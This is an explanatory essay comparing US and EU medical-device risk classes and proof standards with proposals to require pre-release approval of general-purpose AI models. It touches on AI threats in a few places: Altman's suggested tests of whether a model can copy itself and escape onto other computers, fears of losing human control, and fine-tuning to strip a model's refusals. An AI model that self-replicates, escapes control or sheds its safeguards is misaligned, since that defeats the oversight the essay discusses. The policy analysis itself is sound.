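# Medical-device classes and the burden of proof for general-purpose AI models

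## Device classes, burdens of proof and the proposal to apply them to AI

United States law sorts medical devices by risk, requires more evidence for the riskier ones and makes the manufacturer supply it. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and legislators have asked whether a similar regime could govern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In both fields, a new product may do severe harm and nobody yet knows much about it, so a regulator has to decide who must show what, and how strong the evidence must be, before the product reaches large numbers of people.

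### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a firm has tried a new implant on ten patients and none has come to harm, which is only weak evidence that the implant is safe. If the firm bears the burden, it cannot sell the implant until it has tried it on more people. If the regulator bears the burden, the firm can sell the implant on the same evidence until the regulator finds a danger.

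The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision goes in favour of the party that bears the burden. For the implant, it determines how many more patients the firm must study and for how long. A stricter standard keeps more of the dangerous products away from patients, but it also delays good ones and prevents some from ever reaching patients.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes an invented case in which software finds a vein in an image and steers a robotic arm to draw blood. The developer sends a trial design to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. After the FDA approves the design, the developer tests the software in 15 facilities with 50 patients each, aiming to show 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times. The developer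 carries the burden of proof because it cannot sell the software without the trial. The targets set the standard of proof, and the FDA accepts them before the first patient takes part.

All of this happens before sale. Control after sale relies on injury reports, inspections and recalls, and begins only when people are already using the product. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States, and a year later Congress required a review of new drugs before sale. Congress did not create a comparable system for devices until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Scholars call this type of regime "approval regulation". It requires tests and lets the regulator use the results to permit or veto the next step.

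The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk and regulates the riskier ones more strictly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), all device makers must register, report adverse events and follow quality rules, and these general controls are the core of regulation for Class I, the low-risk devices. Class II devices pose moderate risk and usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A device of low or moderate risk that has no such equivalent can go through De Novo classification instead. Class III devices pose the highest risk and need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide clinical evidence that shows a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

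A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into many products. Older sources call these models "foundation models", and people often call the most capable ones at any given time "frontier models". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could write an essay, a computer program or a summary of a patient's notes. Unlike the vein-finding software, it had no single purpose that a regulator could test it against.

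Developers of such models mostly do their own safety testing and decide when to release them, as Financial Express noted in its account of the current debate. Outside testing does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale* with Merlin Stein, made this point to Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, using the UK's AI Safety Institute as an example. Developers had agreed to give the institute early access to their models, but the institute then had to find the risks, and the developers did not have to prove anything.

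### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The comparison with the FDA was already in circulation when it reached a wide audience at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for specific rules in plain English. Marcus first proposed "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He said somebody has to look at a product before a company puts it in front of 100 million people. He then proposed a monitoring agency with authority to recall products, and funding for safety research.

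When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him later, Marcus added that a company seeking a licence would have to make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Outsiders with scientific expertise would judge whether the company had done enough. He also said that he was no expert on agencies and that the right design probably needed elements of several. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, written the following month, Marcus (2023) added that the companies should pay for inspections.

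Altman's proposal sounded similar but set an importantly different standard. He wanted independent audits and an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass a set of specific tests, for example of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. A list of tests is easier to administer than a safety case, and a company knows in advance what it has to do. But the tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list, whereas a safety case requires the company to argue that it has looked for the right dangers.

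Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, stricter where the use is riskier, and none for the underlying technology. This is closer to device law, where a device's class depends largely on the maker's intended use. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She could not see how a regulator would tell the uses apart, and nobody at the hearing had an answer.

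### "Safe before sale"

By the end of 2023, FDA-style oversight of AI had considerable support but had not been worked out in much detail. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed it, and 43 submissions to a US government inquiry into AI accountability mentioned the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute set out to work out the details through a literature review and interviews with 20 experts in industry, universities, think tanks and government. It did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach was the best one for AI.

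The institute bases its case on a comparison with Class III devices, which are complex and novel, can do severe harm, and leave regulators unsure how to detect and limit that harm. It argues that foundation models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous, and that because firms use them across the whole economy, they may also cause systemic harm far beyond that of any device. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement on a common scale, and it would be hard to say what it means for a language model to be more complex than an artificial heart. Stein was more guarded in the interview with Hendrix, saying that the likeness to Class III might hold for current models or only for future ones.

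The institute argues that an approval gate, a point that a product can pass only with sufficient evidence, should come after a risk has become identifiable and before it has spread. This is manageable for medical devices, because regulators broadly agree on how devices cause harm and every path to harm begins with distribution to customers. The right place for a gate is much less clear for AI models. In the institute's example, criminals use GPT-4 to write code for phishing. The danger may have arisen in training, when the model acquired a general ability to program, or at release, when the developer let it answer such requests. It may have spread through a public chatbot, a leak or another company's product.

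The institute proposes more than one gate. The main one would come just before a developer makes a model widely available and would address dangers that do not depend on context. In critical areas such as medicine, the field's existing regulator would run a further gate for each application built on the model. Most of the institute's 16 recommendations relate to these gates. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs in advance, document their data and models, and submit to third-party audits, perhaps with a small supervised release before the wide one. After release, they would report incidents, including near misses, and would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful. The regulator would get powers of investigation and a budget like that of an aviation or nuclear power regulator, funded partly by fees on the larger developers.

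The institute gives two reasons for placing the burden of proof on the developer. First, a company that cannot sell without approval has a strong incentive to share what it knows. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute that firms take an interest in educating the agency for this reason. Second, AI companies have the expertise, so they are best able to produce the evidence and should have to do so.

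Both reasons are good, but they concern only who bears the burden of proof. The paper offers much less on the standard of proof, as the institute acknowledges. There were no accepted benchmarks for the safety of a foundation model in 2023, so the institute suggests basing the gates at first on disclosure and exploratory evidence, then setting firm thresholds as the regulator learns. Until then, a developer would have to prove safety without knowing what counts as proof, and the regulator could refuse or approve almost anything, depending on how cautious or compliant it was.

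The institute also lists limitations of the FDA model, including cost. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies, and the paper suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. In the interview with Hendrix, Dunlop responded to this worry by saying that the price of data and computing power may already be pushing the field towards a handful of firms, with or without regulation. Stein cited an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost developers of the riskiest models less than 2 per cent. He did not say 2 per cent of what, and he conceded that those rules are lighter than the ones he was proposing.

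A deeper problem is that the FDA assesses a narrow range of risks. It examines whether a product safely and effectively does what its maker claims. Trials can miss harms that fall outside the claim or appear only when many people use the product in many settings. For example, one medical algorithm used past spending on patients' care to judge their needs, and so systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because their makers make few specific claims and people use them for many different tasks.

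The last limitation is reliance on industry. The FDA turns to outside experts when it lacks the knowledge it needs, and some of them have conflicts of interest. McKinsey, a consultancy, advised it on opioid policy while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. The institute wants independent experts to counter this, but the paper understates the difficulty. One of its two reasons for placing the burden of proof on developers was that expertise is concentrated in the companies, which also makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether they have met that burden.

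### Drug approval and device classes

The best-known recent version of the proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI. In a podcast interview of 6 October 2026, he said that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that their products are safe before release, as drug companies do. He was not asking for AI development to stop. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes his estimate that a drug company does about $1 billion worth of work to persuade the FDA, and his view that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed-door briefing for US senators that he had just attended.

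Hinton specified a standard of proof for the proposal in a conversation with The Guardian, reported in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He said companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as a warning against releasing a product first and suing its maker afterwards. The history supports him on this point, since the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide. It is less clear what the statistics would measure for AI. A drug trial counts outcomes among patients who resemble the later users, and nobody has an equivalent count for the loss of human control over AI, which is among the harms Hinton fears most.

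The phrase "an FDA for AI" covers two different regimes, drug approval and device regulation. Hinton means drug approval, and Marcus's critics understood him to mean the same. *Safe before sale* takes Class III devices as its model, but it openly borrows from both systems and simplifies where convenient. Its history of the FDA is a history of drug law, and one caption refers to "Class III drugs", although the three risk classes it describes apply to devices.

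A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the first involves fewer than 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third up to 3,000 over one to four years. A device's class determines what evidence it needs, so many devices reach the market without a clinical trial. The FDA also accepts more uncertainty about medical software than about drugs, and relies more on monitoring after release.

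Much of the opposition to the idea concerns how long drug approval takes. On the day of the 2023 hearing, Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objected that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from laboratory to patient, and that slow approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals followed by withdrawals. Replying to Hinton three years later, the technology analyst Alan Al-Qareh argued in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that an AI model is out of date within six months, so any model would be obsolete by the time it was approved, and only the largest firms could afford to wait. He would rather make developers liable for harm and require them to insure against it.

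Device classes partly answer this objection, because they would spare most AI products the long route and keep it for the few that might do severe harm. But the frontier models Hinton has in mind would be among those few, so the complaint about speed still applies to them. Al-Qareh's alternative also falls short for the most severe harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that private insurers cannot cover the largest losses, such as those from nuclear waste and financial crises. A duty to pay compensation also deters little when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

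By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, the first in 1995. The Congressional Research Service reports that most were Class II and entered the market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with a device already on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the share of stand-alone medical software in Class III at only about 2 per cent. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, although in March 2026 it gave a "breakthrough" designation to one such product, an app for patients made by the company RecovryAI.

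## How a product is assigned to a risk class

The FDA can put an AI-enabled device in a class because its maker has to say what the device is for. This stated purpose, called the intended use, also determines whether the product is a medical device at all. An app that counts steps to encourage exercise is not one, because Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. If the maker claims that the same app detects heart disease, the app becomes a device and the maker has to supply evidence, even if the code is unchanged.

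The 2016 law also excludes some software that advises doctors. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and shows the basis for it may fall outside device law, but a program that gives the diagnosis directly to the patient is still covered. The exclusion relies on doctors to catch the program's mistakes, and a doctor with five minutes per patient may not check for them.

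### Classes and controls in the United States

General controls apply to every device. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. These may include performance standards, particular tests or warnings on the label. For Class III devices, general and special controls do not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, so each maker must obtain premarket approval for its own product.

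A higher class means much more work for the maker. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, interviewed a software specialist at a device regulator and three members of a company team that had brought AI features for sorting medical images to market. The team's leader said the biggest difference was between Class I and Class II, because Class II requires much more documentation of how the maker has dealt with risk. Requirements can also differ within a class, because the FDA can exempt a type of Class II device from 510(k) clearance. Several types of AI radiology software have been candidates for such an exemption.

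Classification also depends on precedent. A new device that is substantially equivalent to an earlier Class II device, called its predicate, also goes into Class II. If a device has no predicate, its maker has to either show that the risk is low or moderate and request De Novo classification, or go through premarket approval. In effect, a novel device counts as high-risk until its maker shows otherwise. Nobody has the experience to judge its danger, so the maker has to supply evidence instead. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new type of device with its own special controls, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate.

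### One diagnostic program under three schemes

A hypothetical program examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A family doctor takes the photographs, and the program reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Without treatment, this damage can cause blindness.

In the United States, the maker would seek 510(k) clearance if a similar Class II program were already on sale. If not, it would file a De Novo request and argue that the risk is moderate. The FDA would probably put the program in Class II because it treats nobody, a specialist examines every patient it refers, and a special control could limit missed cases by requiring a minimum accuracy in a clinical study. The maker would find it much harder to argue that the risk is moderate if the program also chose the treatment.

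The EU has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in Class I.

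Rule 11, read literally, puts the retina program in Class III because a missed case can end in blindness. The maker would argue for Class IIa or IIb. A data scientist on the company team told McGarry and colleagues that a missed case may do less harm than expected if the disease progresses slowly and the patient comes back every year. Unnecessary referrals may cost the health system more. The maker would have to persuade one of the approved bodies that assess devices before sale in the EU, which has no equivalent of the FDA's in-house review.

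The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a third scheme in 2014 as non-binding guidance. It assigns software a category from I (lowest) to IV (highest), based on the combination of how serious the patient's condition is and how the software's output is used.

| Patient's condition | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
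|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software informs care if it adds to what a doctor already knows and drives care if it guides the next step, such as a referral. Diabetic eye disease is serious because early treatment prevents lasting damage, but it is rarely an emergency. The program falls into category II if its maker says that it helps doctors decide whom to refer, and into category III if the maker says that it diagnoses the disease.

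The regulator's specialist told McGarry and colleagues that the classification rules hardly address automation beyond broad ideas such as informing or driving treatment. The nearest equivalent in AI is whether a person approves each output, supervises the system or takes no part. These differences matter for the retina program because a doctor who looks at the photographs can correct an error that would otherwise reach the patient.

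### What could replace intended use

All three schemes require a description of who will use a product, on whom and for what decision. A general-purpose model has no such description. Its developer could claim a very broad purpose, but the evidence would then have to be just as broad. The regulator's specialist warned that a company claiming to monitor all aspects of diabetes would need 20 years "to get enough evidence". Evidence for a general-purpose model would take longer to gather, because the model also answers questions on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

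Device law also requires a product that falls into several classes to meet the requirements of the highest. This rule would put a general-purpose model in Class III because a few people might use it to choose a drug dose, even though most use it for letters and homework. The developer could try to avoid this by forbidding medical use in its terms of service. The model would then officially fall into a low class while people kept asking it about their medicines. A regulator therefore needs a sign of danger that does not depend on a list of uses or on the developer's own description.

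The EU AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to classify general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The developer may present evidence that its model is an exception. As with novel medical devices in the United States, the product starts in the stricter group and the developer has to argue for removing it.

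As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, although users might not be able to tell the two models apart.

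The main advantage of compute as a criterion is that it is easy to administer. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it is hard to hide. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that large training runs need large data centres, whose operators may notice a run that the developer does not report.

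The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor measure of what the model can do. Better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and later changes can make a finished model more capable with little extra computation. A small model trained on genetic data may be more dangerous than a huge one trained on film scripts. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) criticised this threshold because it lay just above the largest model then in operation and so exempted every existing system. As developers train larger models, a fixed threshold will instead catch more and more that are no longer remarkable. The institute also objected that the danger depends heavily on where people use a model.

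Products could also be classed by the size of their developer. Large companies can afford compliance departments, and failures in their products reach more people. A size threshold would spare students and small firms, but it would miss a small organisation with a dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell expect that such organisations could become more common as training gets cheaper and developers modify existing models. It is also unclear which companies count as developers. The AI Now Institute observes that Walmart would be an AI company if the definition included every firm that builds AI for its own use.

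The number of users is a better measure of a model's reach than the developer's revenue or staff numbers, but nobody knows it until after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore lists two sets of measures for sorting models into tiers. Before release, a regulator could look at the kinds of input and output a model handles, how general it is, how the developer will distribute it and how easily others can adapt it. After release, the regulator could count the applications built on the model, their users and the number of queries. The institute does not give weights or cut-off points for these measures, and it leaves open whether to have tiers at all.

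It does require that the regulator be able to move models between tiers quickly. In the United States, Congress would have to grant this power in clear terms. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The AI Now Institute therefore advises that a law creating an AI agency expressly empower the agency to interpret unclear terms. Without such a clause, a developer could go to court over the meaning of "general-purpose" before the regulator had tested any models.

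The remaining option is to classify models by measured capability, which AI companies already do in their own safety rules. OpenAI's High level covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and its Critical level covers models that could open up new ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

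Capability comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. Measuring it would flag a small, cheap model that could help someone make a weapon, but not a large model that couldn't. However, a developer can measure capability only once there is a model to test, which is too late to decide whether the training should go ahead. Like the tests that Altman proposed, capability evaluations can also miss dangers that nobody listed, and a model that fails a dangerous task today may manage it next month with better tools. OpenAI and Anthropic also write their own capability levels and apply them to their own models, whereas the FDA decides a device's class, even if the maker argues for a lower one.

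A regulator could combine these measures, since they become available at different times. It could use compute to decide which models need testing, test results to decide which controls apply before release, and the number of users to decide whether a model needs stricter controls later. Even combined, these measures would not identify the benefit to weigh against the harm, as a device's intended use does.

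### The conditions for approval regulation

Classifying a model achieves little if the regulator cannot enforce the controls for that class. Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and devices and asked whether frontier models meet them.

The regulator must first be able to identify the product and the firm. For a drug, the product is a molecule and the firm is the sponsor, the company that submits the application, whether or not it discovered the molecule. The developers of frontier models are also well known, but other companies often deploy the models and may add their own safeguards or leave them out. These companies affect the risk but lack the developer's expertise and inside knowledge of the model.

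The risk must also be measurable. Many medicines strain the liver, so drug regulators know to look for liver damage, have tests for it and can estimate its probability from trials with many patients. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do the same for AI, where some of the feared harms have never occurred and there may be others that no one has thought of. They compare this with the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests gave no warning because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

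Another condition is that the regulator can see whether the tests take place. A company that wants to study a new drug in the United States has to register the study with the FDA, and hospitals and funders also know about it. Even for drugs, this visibility is far from complete. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had carried out only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies. AI developers do much of their testing in private, record it inconsistently and have reasons not to share it. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing on this scale exists for AI.

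The last condition is enforceability, which means the regulator must be able to detect and stop violations. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell partly because insurers will not pay for them, but people can use AI without an insurer. The cost of training could make enforcement easier if it limits the field to a few companies that a regulator can watch. But a developer could still move to a country with weaker rules, and its models might cause harm in the country it left.

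Carpenter and Ezell see measuring risk and enforcing the rules as the greatest obstacles. They suspect that the conditions for approval regulation do not yet exist for frontier AI, but they think this could change. When the American government began to regulate medicines in 1906, it could only inspect them and remove them from sale. It made proof of effectiveness compulsory in 1962, after decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation but later moved towards it, so a country that regulates early does not necessarily lose out to others. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that such a slow approach is dangerous for AI, because if the most severe harm comes first, there may be no opportunity to learn from it.

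### When a modified model becomes a new product

The requirement for an identifiable product is very hard to apply to AI, although it sounds like the easiest of these conditions. Suppose a regulator has approved a model and three customers then adapt it. A law firm fine-tunes it (trains it further) on contracts. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to comply with requests it used to refuse. A software company leaves the model unchanged but connects it to a web browser and lets it run programs.

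If every change creates a new product, the regulator will face thousands of applications, most of them for harmless changes like the law firm's. But if no change does, the approval will also cover the hobbyist's version, which no longer behaves like the model the regulator tested. Carpenter and Ezell note that both fine-tuning and the software around a model can change the risk, but they do not settle which changes should create a new product. They add that a newly trained model with the same design and data as an approved one perhaps should not count as new.

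A reasonable criterion would be whether the change could invalidate the evidence for the approval. The law firm's version would normally remain covered by the approval, unless the extra training weakened the model's refusals. The hobbyist's version would not be covered if the regulator had approved the model because it refused dangerous requests. The software company's version would be a new product if the original tests had covered only the model without tools, since a model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run programs.

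This criterion does not settle who would apply for the new approval. The software company could, but the hobbyist will not, and the regulator may never learn that his version exists. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a particular problem if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), because anyone can then copy and change the model without the developer knowing.

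The original developer would therefore have to deal with such changes in advance. If it intends to publish the weights, it should assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, and test a version without them. If customers will be able to connect tools, it should test the model with the best tools available. This puts the burden of proof on the party best able to meet it, but the developer cannot test the model with tools that do not exist yet. Researchers are also trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, which would keep the original evidence valid for longer. Carpenter and Ezell treat the potential of such methods as an open question.

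A regulator needs a clear definition of a product both to approve it and to tell which incidents count as evidence about it. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of hip-implant patients because they all have the same implant. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a regulator needs to know whether the fault lies in the underlying model, which hundreds of other products may share, or in one company's changes to it.

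Approval may have to begin before there is a product to sell. A drug that fails in trials is generally not sold and harms nobody, but an unreleased model can do harm if somebody steals the weights or builds a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, or for the data centre that stores the resulting model. A class based on compute would suit this purpose better than one based on capability or use, because only compute is known at that stage.

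### A gate for the model or for the application

Regulators could avoid these difficulties by regulating finished products and leaving the general-purpose model alone. The AI Now Institute came close to this position after bringing together doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, former officials and others to discuss whether AI needed an FDA. It did not ask them to reach a consensus, but many concluded that AI did not need an FDA, at least not in that exact form.

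The institute argues that the FDA's methods work best at the level of the application, because that is the only level at which a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might do harm. With drugs, the FDA likewise has some control over ingredient suppliers but concentrates on the finished medicine.

A second reason is that a regulator may need to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. The FDA may accept a drug with serious side effects if it treats a serious disease, so it has to assess safety and effectiveness together. A regulator could likewise assess whether software that selects job applicants picks better candidates than the existing method and whether it treats applicants fairly. The institute stresses that the employer buys such software while the applicants bear the consequences, often without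 knowing that the employer uses it. A regulator can take account of this imbalance only if it knows what the software will be used for.

The institute wants developers of the underlying models at least to document how they built them and what data they used, so that regulators can assess the products that contain the models. It also suggests looking to financial regulation, where regulators have experience with failures that spread from one firm to many others.

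The weakness of this position is that some of the most dangerous users, such as criminals who use a model to write phishing messages, would never apply for approval because they are not bringing a product to market. A public chatbot could itself count as an application, and requiring approval for it would prevent some misuse. But that requirement would not cover a model whose weights are free to download, and it might not cover one that programmers can access directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point about relying on the companies that build on a model, because a danger may already have spread by the time they find it. These companies may also be unable to find it, because they depend on the developer for information about the model.

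The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an FDA rule on ready-made software to support its proposal for gates at both levels. A company that builds such software into a system for a high-risk setting needs additional approval unless the software is already approved for that use. By analogy, a general-purpose model that had passed the first gate could go into most products without further approval. An energy company would still need the energy regulator's approval to use the model in critical equipment, but the institute expects this second approval to be substantially easier to get.

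The second approval probably should not be easier, because the first would give the energy regulator little information about how the model behaves in a control room. A project manager on the company team told McGarry and colleagues that engineers understand the parts of a complex system in great detail but are much less sure how the parts will act together, which is why the team considered trials in real working conditions so important. An energy regulator that relied on the first approval might skip the trials it needed. The AI Now Institute's objection also remains, since the first regulator would have to approve a model without knowing most of its uses.

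This objection is strongest against a general certificate that a model is safe. It is weaker against an approval requirement limited to a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that are much the same whichever product contains the model. A regulator could enforce that requirement without knowing every use of the model, and leave reliability, fairness and benefit to the regulators of particular applications. This would lose part of the value of FDA approval, because nobody would weigh the model's benefits before its release. But it would address misuse that approval of individual applications cannot, and the certificate would cover only what the tests had examined.

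In the United States, requiring approval for AI models also raises a constitutional problem. The newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-like approval process for tools that generate speech would look like prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. This objection is weaker for the retina program, whose medical claim a regulator can check, than for a model that writes about any subject. Marketing triggers the approval requirement for drugs, but marketing is itself a form of speech, so the AI Now Institute suggests that sale might be a safer trigger for AI. However, a rule based on sale would not cover a model that its developer gives away.

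## What counts as proof for the highest-risk devices

A regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough, whatever triggers the duty to seek approval. For Class III devices, US law requires a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness." That phrase is vague on its own, and is mostly defined in one section of the FDA's regulations, 21 CFR 860.7.

### Reasonable assurance and valid scientific evidence

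Under that section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA considers who the device is for, the conditions of its use, its reliability, and how its probable benefit to health compares with the injury or illness it may cause. The section was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, in July 2026 (*Medical Device Classification Procedures*, 2026).

A device counts as safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with proper instructions and warnings. It counts as effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target patients. Safety therefore depends on the patient as well as the device. Suppose a new heart pump causes a stroke in one patient in ten. The benefits may still outweigh the risks for people who would otherwise die within months, but not for people with mild heart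 failure who could live for years on tablets. The FDA could approve the pump for the sicker patients only, and the label would have to name that group.

A manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". Under the regulation, this can come from well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market. The regulation excludes isolated case reports, random experience, reports that lack the detail needed for scientific evaluation, and unsubstantiated opinions.

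The excluded material can still count against a device. A surgeon's letter about one patient who died may lead the FDA to question the device's safety, even though a letter about one who did well would not help the maker's case.

The U.S. Code makes well-controlled investigations the default proof that a device is effective, but it lets the FDA accept other valid evidence if that evidence is sufficient and qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the device will do what its maker claims. A Class III device can therefore, in principle, reach the market on a study with no control group. Drug law is stricter. It requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones. The FDA traditionally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, although since 1997 it has been able to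 accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

There are practical reasons for the difference. Engineers can learn a lot about a device before it touches a patient, for instance by opening and closing a heart valve in a machine millions of times. Blinding is also harder, since a surgeon knows which implant she is putting in. Makers also keep changing their devices, so the tested version may be out of date by the time a long trial ends. Critics now make the same complaint about approval for AI models. But these reasons are weaker when the result depends on how the patient's body responds.

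### From the test bench to the decision

Renal denervation is a treatment for high blood pressure. The nerves around the arteries to the kidneys help keep blood pressure up, so a doctor threads a catheter (a thin tube) into these arteries and uses heat to destroy some of the nerves through the artery wall. Suppose a company wants to sell such a catheter for patients whose blood pressure stays high despite medication.

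The company's engineers first test the catheter in the laboratory, checking that the tip reaches the right temperature, the shaft does not break, the materials are not toxic and sterilisation works. They also treat animals and examine the arteries for burns and narrowing. These tests can show that the catheter destroys nerves without seriously damaging the artery, but not that a patient's blood pressure will fall and stay down.

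Once it has permission to test the catheter on people, the company usually runs a small study to find obvious dangers and improve the technique. It then runs the pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for the application. The company fixes in advance which patients to enrol, what to compare the catheter with, which outcome to measure and what result will count as success.

The plan also fixes the number of patients. Suppose the company considers an extra fall in blood pressure of 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) worthwhile, and the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The company accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect of 5 mmHg. The standard formula represents these limits by the values 1.96 and 0.84, so each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² = 141 patients.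 If the company expected an extra fall of 10 mmHg, it would need only about 35 patients per group. A company that overestimates its device's effect will therefore plan a trial too small to detect the real effect reliably.

The application contains full reports of these studies, a description of how the company makes the catheter, and the proposed label. FDA doctors, engineers and statisticians review it and often ask for further analyses, and inspectors visit the factory. For a novel device, the FDA may also convene an advisory panel of outside specialists. The company and FDA staff present the data to the panel at a public meeting. The panel then votes on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

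The FDA then approves the catheter, asks for more evidence or refuses. It may approve on condition that the company follows patients for several more years. Approval covers only this catheter and this use. If the company later wants to offer it to people who would rather not take tablets, it has to submit new evidence.

### How strong the evidence has been

The evidence has often been weaker than this procedure suggests. In 2009 Sanket Dhruva, Lisa Bero and Rita Redberg examined the studies behind the FDA's approvals of high-risk cardiovascular devices. Only a minority of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random, and even fewer used blinding, which keeps patients or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. In 2017 Dhruva, Redberg and Sarah Zheng examined the studies behind major changes to high-risk devices already on the market, and found that most of these were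 not randomised either.

Renal denervation shows why blinding matters. In the early trials, blood pressure fell sharply after the procedure, but the patients and their doctors knew who had received it. The SYMPLICITY HTN-3 trial, published in 2014, gave the comparison group a sham procedure, in which doctors sedated the patients and X-rayed their kidney arteries but did not treat the nerves. Neither the patients nor the staff who measured their blood pressure knew who had received the real treatment. Blood pressure fell substantially in both groups, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

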